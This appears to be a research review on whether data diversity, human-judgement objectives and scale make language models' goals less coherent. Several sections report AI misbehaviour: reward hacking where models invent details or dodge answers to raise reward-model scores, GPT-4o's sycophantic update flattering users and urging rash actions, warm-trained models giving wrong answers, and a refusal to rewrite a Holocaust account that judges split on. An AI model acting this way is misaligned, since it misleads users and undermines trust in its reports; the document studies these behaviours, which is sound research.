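If varied data made a model's goals less consistent, narrow training should make them more consistent. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that narrow training leaves strong traces in a model's activations. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one purpose from one of seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial advice, to love cats, or to play a guessing game with a secret word.

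The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web passages and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens. Although the passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, when the team translated the difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training topic. When the team amplified the difference while the cat-loving model was writing a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent that could see these results and ask the models five questions identified at least the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

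Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. A model that sees only documents about cake can reduce its error by always expecting cake. To test this, they removed the difference from the internal activity of three small models. All three got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting unrelated text.

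The team then mixed as many as 80,000 passages of general web text into the 40,000 training documents about a false fact. Adding one passage for every ten documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of passages and documents, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B.

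Less overfitting explains the fading traces better than diluted goals do. A model that no longer shows traces of cake when processing an unrelated web page may still hold the same beliefs about cake. Llama's weaker belief in the false facts looks more like dilution, but a belief about oven temperatures isn't a goal. The mixing experiments covered only the false-fact models. A direct test would mix web text into the cat-loving model's training and check whether it still favoured cats and did so equally in every setting.

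Minder and colleagues also found that the kind of broad training that produces a chatbot left few or no traces. They warn that narrowly trained models may therefore be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary ones. They examined some of the models from the experiments on emergent misalignment, so the warning applies to those experiments too.

### Training on contradictions

Contradictory data is the most likely of the three changes to make a model's goals less coherent, because extra capacity cannot remove a contradiction. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on math problems that appeared with both right and wrong solutions, one of each for the 5,000 problems in the main set. The wrong solutions contained random mistakes in some versions and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in others.

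Krestnikov measured the share of probability that a model gave to the right solution, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the mistakes in the data were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it leaned towards the truth. Smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they spread probability over wrong solutions that were not in their training data. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, models of every size learned two incompatible systems without settling on either, and scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Roughly half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when the solutions were equally long.

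Larger models still had this problem. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the right solution's share fell from about 5 percentage points above half to 7 below when the models could learn which wrong answer would appear. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, which left the right answer slightly ahead. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

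The experiment also shows that a common test of consistency, comparing the right answer with a single wrong one, can mislead. Suppose the right answer makes up half the training data and ten wrong answers share the rest equally. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong answer 5%, so the right answer wins every comparison even though the model doesn't favour truth over error. On a test of this type, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the right answer in 87.4% of pairs. Researchers testing a model trained on conflicting opinions could similarly mistake the most common opinion in its data for a settled value.

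Krestnikov's models learned sums, so their divided answers show only that training does not automatically resolve a systematic disagreement. Training on values may work differently. *VAL-Bench* (2025) makes the untested suggestion that disagreement in the training text could even be useful, by helping a model learn how firmly to hold each belief. For example, near-universal support for vaccines would lead a model to believe in them strongly, while mixed opinions about technology would leave it with only a weak belief that technology is good in itself. Such a model could be coherent and still be uncertain.

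Some researchers train models to be more consistent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) observes that ordinary training does not generally make a model's explanations match its behaviour, and rewards the model when they match. *VC-Soup* (2026) applies the idea of conflicting gradients to values. An example that teaches a model to be more helpful may also make it less harmless, so the method discards examples that strengthen one value but weaken another and trains on the rest. Both papers treat inconsistency as a problem to fix, but neither shows that larger or more varied training data causes it.

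The claim that more varied data makes a model's goals less coherent is therefore mostly untested. Few experiments vary diversity or contradiction while holding model size fixed, and Krestnikov's, which comes closest, measures answers to mathematical problems rather than goals. A proper test would train three models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One would learn from a few sources that agree, another from many sources on different subjects, and the third from many sources that disagree about the same subjects. Researchers would then ask each model to choose between outcomes in several settings and count how often its choices contradict each other. They would need to do this before and after giving the models identical post-training, because a base model that imitates many authors who disagree might still become an assistant with steady preferences.

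## What changes when the training objective rests on human judgement?

In the usual method, the assistant is trained on the scores of a reward model, not directly on human ratings. People who rate answers disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, but the reward model combines their opinions into one number per answer, which removes much of the disagreement. This matters if contradictory data is the kind most likely to make a model's goals less coherent, because ratings would then seem risky to train on directly.

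### From comparisons to a single reward

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards. It predicts the share of raters who prefer A to B using only the difference between A's reward and B's. If two thirds of raters prefer A, the prediction is exact when A's reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's.

Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so the votes form a cycle like the one a mixture of authors can produce. To match these votes, A's reward would have to be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's and C's 0.69 above A's, which is impossible because A's reward would then be 2.08 above itself. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison, because each answer wins half of its comparisons overall.

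The cycle disappears because a reward model that gives each answer to a prompt a single number can't rank the answers in a cycle, however much its raters disagreed. Reinforcement learning on these rewards would not push the assistant towards any of the three answers, so its choice among them would depend mostly on its earlier training. It might still choose inconsistently, but only because the reward doesn't favour any one answer.

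The tie depends on the groups being the same size. If they make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the raters, the votes still form a cycle: A beats B with 65%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. But A's average share of the vote across its two contests is 52.5%, B's is 55% and C's is 42.5%. So B gets the highest reward, and training pushes the assistant towards it, even though 65% of raters prefer A to B.

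### Differences between raters that the data leaves out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general rule behind this example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income or instructions. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

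The rule does not account for how much a choice matters to each person. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students who mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading about the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2. But an answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, and the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

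If the 20% gained only 2 points each, the average effect would be −0.4, but the raters would make the same choices. Comparisons alone therefore can't show which case is true, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons. The standard method does rank answers correctly when the disagreement is just noise of the same kind for every answer. The resulting assistant serves poorer students badly, but it behaves consistently, leaving the grant out every time.

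The conflict is sharper when raters follow different instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for the combined model. But the harmlessness model agreed with raters about which ordinary answer was more helpful only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, while the combined model agreed 68.2% of the time.

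The combined reward is a fixed trade-off, though nobody chose it. An assistant trained on it would probably resist some jailbreaks and fall for others, which could look from outside like wavering between two goals.

Developers can keep some of the information that is lost when each answer gets a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range means that hidden differences matter a lot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut one such model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without making it less accurate about helpfulness. All these results are for reward models, not for assistants trained on them.

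### What happened to GPT-4o

Commercial developers often add several rewards together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

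OpenAI trains its models with a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

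A small change in the weight on user approval can change which answer training favours. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.4. The total is a single number in both cases, so the extra signal moves the model from one kind of answer to another without giving it two goals.

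The update did well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy then and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval was a poor check for sycophancy because sycophantic answers tend to win approval. In a study later published in *Science*, people preferred sycophantic chatbots even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

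OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not mention any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal may have mattered less than its account suggests. The episode is some evidence against scattered goals, because a model that tries to please whoever it is talking to would flatter them, encourage their anger and support their rash decisions. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could capture every preference. A model that pleases each of them in turn will often contradict itself.

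### Training for warmth

Developers can also train a model to have a quality that people judge, such as warmth, without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations with people, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same. They trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then compared how the warm and original models answered factual and medical questions.

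The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the original models on average. The *Nature* version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), breaks this down into rises of 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstracts of both versions give a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

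Two checks suggest that warmth was responsible. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics tests barely changed, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style, and the cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. Simply instructing models to be warm had a similar but weaker effect.

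The training involved no raters and no reward model, so the experiment doesn't test the judgement claim directly. It is relevant because changing the models' tone also changed what they told people was true. The sadness result is also some of the better evidence for a loss of consistency, because a warm model's accuracy depends more on the mood of the person asking. This could equally mean that the model is torn between comfort and accuracy or that it has learned to put comfort first, most of all when comfort seems most needed. Ibrahim and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since they think the training changed how models weigh accuracy against other aims of a conversation.

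### Written rules that conflict

Developers also decide which answers to reward by using a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. If two of its principles conflict, a grader may reward an answer under one and mark down a similar answer under the other.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a punchy paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an AI grader scored how far each answer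 favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

The researchers then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. All five models broke the Spec in 0.7% of the scenarios where they mostly agreed with each other, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. For example, when a user asks for risky information that has legitimate uses in research, answering breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

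The judges also had trouble agreeing. Any two gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal acceptable, as polite pushback in the user's interest. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation, because the Spec lets users transform their own material. If judges like these supplied the reward, the assistant's training would depend on which judge scored the answer.

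Judged objectives could plausibly lead to scattered goals in that way, but the study doesn't show that they do. Its measure compares different models, so it can't show whether one model would give the same answer twice. The differences between companies look fairly orderly, which they probably wouldn't if the models had no settled priorities. Claude models consistently favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini models favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI models and Grok favoured efficiency. The pattern was less clear for some values, such as personal growth.

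In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and an updated chain of command explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company also dropped most of its detailed style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this is because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI does not present the change as a response to the stress tests, but the change is one way to handle the conflicts found in them, because a model that understands the purposes of two conflicting rules can use those purposes to help decide what to do.

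A short list of values is also easier to rank. Five values form only ten pairs, so an author can decide which value should win in each, whereas 3,307 values form nearly 5.5 million. But broad values leave many disputes to be settled when they are applied. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether care for the great-grandmother's memory should count against what her descendant asked for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document, as *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports, so any effect on their consistency is still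 unknown.

### Focused on the wrong thing

The new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". An assistant that did only this would tell one user that taxes should rise and another that they should fall, depending on what each seemed to believe. A researcher who compared only its statements about tax would find it incoherent, but one who also knew what each user believed could predict nearly every statement. The assistant would be reliably pursuing a single goal, though the wrong one. If its goals were incoherent, knowing the users' beliefs would do little to help predict its statements.

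Experiments on reward over-optimisation show how training can produce failures this regular. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

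The researchers expressed the gold score R in terms of d, the distance that the model's behaviour had moved from its starting point. (d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) When the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best,

R = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d).

α measures the early gains, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, true quality rises to a peak of 1 at d = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4.

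Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. This is weak evidence against the idea that scale amplifies the harm from an objective based on human judgement, because it comes from only two models, both small by 2026 standards.

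Later researchers have found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training run on medical questions in which a rubric supplied the reward. An independent measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh ratings slows the process, but with diminishing gains. The survey adds that sustained optimisation favours narrow, repetitive patterns, which are nearly the opposite of scattered behaviour.

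Whether a flawed reward does damage depends on which behaviour its errors favour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the best-scoring one does no harm.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how those errors affect behaviour. They took small models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, and built a reward model on each. Both reward models predicted held-out comparisons with 79.8% accuracy. The researchers then trained a copy of each language model against each reward model and tested all the copies on two sets of 300 questions, one about ordinary facts and the other about studies, laws, novels and companies that do not exist.

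| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before reinforcement learning) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before reinforcement learning) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model's scores depended much on whether an answer was correct. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, so the language models trained with it learned to make things up. The Llama one gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, so the language models learned to explain how to look the answer up instead of giving it. The same starting model therefore acquired opposite habits from two equally accurate reward models.

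Sycophancy hardly changed with training, because neither reward model scored answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion much differently from others. The language models were already inclined to give such answers. So an objective based on human judgement doesn't automatically make a model seek approval, but it does when seeking approval raises the score, as it may have for GPT-4o.

In the table, "focused but wrong" describes the results under the Qwen reward model better than those under the Llama one. Invention became almost universal under the Qwen reward model, but under the Llama one the Qwen language model still answered a third of the factual questions, and the Llama language model still made up details 30% of the time. True quality also levelled off in these runs without a substantial fall, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.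 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a strict definition of over-optimisation that requires true quality to fall as the proxy score rises, and these runs would not meet it. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy's score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. This experiment, like Gao's, used AI models in place of human raters. Real raters are less consistent than any fixed model, so the errors they pass on might also be less regular.

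Wang and colleagues also examined three public series of larger models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose developers trained them first on comparisons between answers and then on checkable rewards. The share of answers with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during the first stage and stayed flat during the second. However, the two stages used different tasks, which could also explain the difference, and a formatting habit is very different from a goal.

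## Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

The best-known study of preference coherence used forced choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models were more coherent. A stricter test from June 2026 found no such trend.

### From choices to a utility function

Suppose a model chooses between a kayak, a car and $10,000, two at a time. It prefers the money to the car and the car to the kayak, so transitivity requires it to prefer the money to the kayak. If it instead picks the kayak over the money, its choices form a cycle. A trader could exploit this by charging a small fee for each swap until the model had its original option back, minus the fees.

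A utility function goes further than a ranking by giving each outcome a number, such as the average value μ that Mazeika and colleagues estimate from a model's choices. Suppose the model picks the car over the kayak 69% of the time and the money over the car 76% of the time. If the combined spread for each pair is 1, the car is worth 0.5 more than the kayak, and the money is worth 0.7 more than the car. The money is then worth 1.2 more than the kayak, so the model should pick the money over the kayak 88% of the time. If it does so only 40% of the time, no set of values can fit all three percentages.

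A high rate of cycles can be a sign of weak preferences as well as contradictory ones. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. If a model has a fixed ranking but departs from it in a share e of its choices, whatever the pair, the probability of a cycle is

e(1 − e).

That is 9% when e is 10%, and about 1% when e is 1%. Cycles can therefore become rarer because a model is more decisive, even if its ranking stays the same.

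### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones. The models they list range from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to a version of Llama with 405 billion. The outcomes in the test range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Their paper puts the number of outcomes at 500, while later papers that reuse the set put it at 510.

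Since 510 outcomes form almost 130,000 pairs, the researchers didn't ask about every pair. They first asked about a random selection and fitted utilities to the answers. Then they focused on pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few questions. They usually asked each question ten times.

The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately. Larger models were more decisive too, which may explain part of the fall in cycles.

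The preferences also carried over to other kinds of questions. More capable models valued a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typos or put a long software log before them.

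We would expect the opposite if scale made a model's goals less coherent. But the models also differed in their training data and post-training, so the result may not be due to size alone. All of them were chat models, so the study can't show whether the preferences came from pre-training or post-training.

### The ladder test

A utility function that fits one fixed set of choices may not fit new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether models' preferences stay coherent when an outcome gets better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

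From the 510 outcomes, they kept those with a quality that could vary by degree. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, forming a seven-step ladder with the original. An invented example is a ladder that runs from a town where the buses hardly ever come to one where they are never late. GPT-5.5 checked whether the steps were clearly ordered and whether only the intended quality changed. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

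The researchers compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model. For each ladder and comparison statement, the model's seven win rates form a curve, so each model produced 3,000 curves. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.

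A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth figure were 45%, the curve would fail, because the model would have picked that version less often (9 times out of 20) than the worse version before it (10 times out of 20).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
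| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5, post-trained | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GLM-4.5, base model | 10.1% | Not tested |

Scores averaged 59.5% over all 16 combinations of model and setting, and they did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard both with and without reasoning. Two much smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning.

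When the models chose directly between two versions of an outcome on the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Their failures therefore conflict with their own direct choices, not just with the researchers' opinion of what is better.

### Is the test too strict?

A curve fails if it dips even once across its seven steps. If a model had an independent 92% chance of getting each of the six moves between steps right, only about 61% of its curves would pass, which is close to the actual average. On average, the best-fitting curve that moved in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates, and 77.2% of the curves had a statistically reliable upward trend.

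Chance variation is probably not the main cause of the dips. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time and report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. But they acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too alike for a model to tell apart, in which case a dip between them would reflect a flaw in the ladder.

The test also passes flat curves, which makes it lenient in this respect. A model that always answered "A" would pick each step in exactly half of the trials, and all of its curves would pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. At least 22% of its curves must therefore have passed without one. Some flat curves are sensible, since a model should always choose a cure for cancer over a bus service, however good the service is. The score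 doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the model ignored the improvement.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, and Nano with reasoning outscored Standard without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. The evidence from other families is weaker. Reasoning added about four points for Opus 4.6 and two for Nemotron, but it lowered the post-trained GLM-4.5's score by almost nine.

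Some of the improvement in GPT-5.4 may come from flatter curves. With reasoning, the share of curves with a reliable upward trend fell in all three models, for example from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano. But Nano's choices also became more predictable. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 80% of the pairs, using the step and the comparison statement, and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.85 to 0.94 with reasoning. When they shuffled the steps, the score still rose from 0.62 to 0.68, so the order of the steps explains only part of the gain.

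Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning helps a model use values it already has and does not create new ones, because it helped most on subjects where the models were already fairly coherent. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 Standard went from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The pattern is the opposite across models, since Nano started with the lowest score of the three and gained the most.

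### Distillation and post-training

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might itself make a model more coherent. That could explain why Mini did better than Standard. It would also fit the idea that a model picks up its inconsistencies from the many authors it imitates, since a distilled model learns partly from a single author, the larger model. But the paper doesn't test this or show how OpenAI trained either model. A proper test would compare two models of the same size, one distilled and one not.

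The largest gap in the results is between the GLM-4.5 base model, at 10.1%, and its post-trained version, at 79.5% without reasoning. At first sight, this strongly supports the view that post-training turns a mixture of characters into one assistant with steadier preferences. It is also evidence against the idea that post-training makes a model's goals less coherent, although we can't tell from it whether human ratings, checkable rewards or example answers caused the increase.

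However, the researchers scored the two versions differently. They counted the post-trained model's written answers but used the base model's probabilities for each possible answer. Win rates based on 20 answers often tie, and a tie counts as a pass. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so if the researchers used them directly, a drop from 61.2% to 61.1% would have made a curve fail.

Other results suggest that the gap in coherence is smaller than it looks. A reliable upward trend appeared in 87.4% of the base model's curves and 79.1% of the post-trained version's. An appendix describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 87.4% figure. Scoring both versions from their probabilities would show how much of the gap is real.

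### Religion and personal freedom

Scores varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models averaged 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion, compared with 68% on life and species. With reasoning, the averages were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, and that the models reproduce the contradictions in what people write. This explanation is consistent with Krestnikov's finding that models trained on two incompatible systems of arithmetic learned both.

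The evidence for this is weak, because the religion score comes from one ladder, the personal freedom score from three and the life and species score from four. One badly written ladder could explain the whole religion result. The high life and species score could come partly from flat curves, if saving a species beat most of the comparison statements at every step. A better test would use many ladders per subject and measure separately how much people disagree about each one.

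### How both studies can be right

The comparisons in the two studies differ in difficulty. Most sets of three random outcomes include large differences in value, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid strike, which a model can easily rank consistently. The steps of a ladder are close together by design, so a model may rank them less consistently, just as a person who would always take a holiday over a parking fine might waver between two similar hotels.

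The scores are also closer than they seem. Seven steps form 21 pairs, and a curve can fail because one pair is out of order. If every failed curve had only one such pair, an average failure rate of 40.5% would mean that fewer than 2% of all pairs were out of order. Many of those would not produce a cycle. For example, if the win rate drops from 100% to 95%, the model still prefers both versions to the alternative.

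The disagreement about scale is harder to resolve. Mazeika and colleagues included several models with under 2 billion parameters, while the smallest model in the ladder test had 3 billion, and most of the models in that test came from a later generation. Coherence may rise quickly among small models and then level off. Neither study found the general decline in larger models that the suspicion about scale implies.

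### Noise or several rankings?

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistent choices as noise around one set of values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead switch between several internally consistent rankings. A mixture of authors can produce cyclic preferences in the same way, even when no single author has them.

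Researchers gave seven open models pairs of items from four sets of 50 and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model has a single ranking with the same noise for every item, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

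That alone doesn't rule out the statistical model Mazeika and colleagues use, because it lets some outcomes have noisier values than others, and unequal noise can also break the rule. True cycles are better evidence against it. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking would produce those choices, however noisy each item's value was.

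Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and tested it on pairs it had not seen. In most cases it predicted the choices at least as well as a single ranking did. They also calculated the effective number of rankings from the weight π on each one:

exp(−Σ π log π)

Two equally common rankings count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. On the runaway-car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had 1.9 rankings by this count, while the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B had only one, which favored protecting children and pregnant women. On jokes, the smaller model had one ranking and the larger had 3.1. This pair of models doesn't clearly show whether preferences become more coherent with scale.

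A model that produces several rankings may not have several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third for population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. The researchers also have no independent evidence, such as from the models' internal activity, that the rankings exist inside the models.

### When the model has to do what it chose

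In most of these tests, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had each of 20 models start on the task it picked. Some choices were between questions to answer, and others were between pieces of professional work. On the questions, preference cycles became rarer as capability rose (correlation −0.67), which supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding with a newer set of models.

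The trend depends partly on how researchers treat some models' habit of choosing an option by its position, first or second. Without the six models with the strongest habit, the correlation on questions was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. A similar exclusion for professional tasks weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep all the models, because a model whose choice depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the cause.

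By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues hold that always answering "A" can express indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The interpretation matters because a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent in their analysis, but its choices would form cycles about a quarter of the time if the options appeared in random order, and it would get a perfect score for strict monotonicity on the ladders.

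*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models make trade-offs. Eight models played a points game in six scenarios. In five, the choice worth the most points also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or less computing power, at a strength from 0 to 10. In the sixth, a choice worth fewer points brought free time. Choices changed reliably with the strength of the penalty or reward in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, but Mikaelson and colleagues found meaningful coherence in only five of the 48. However, the instructions told the models to maximise their points, so a model that ignored every penalty may just have been following instructions consistently.

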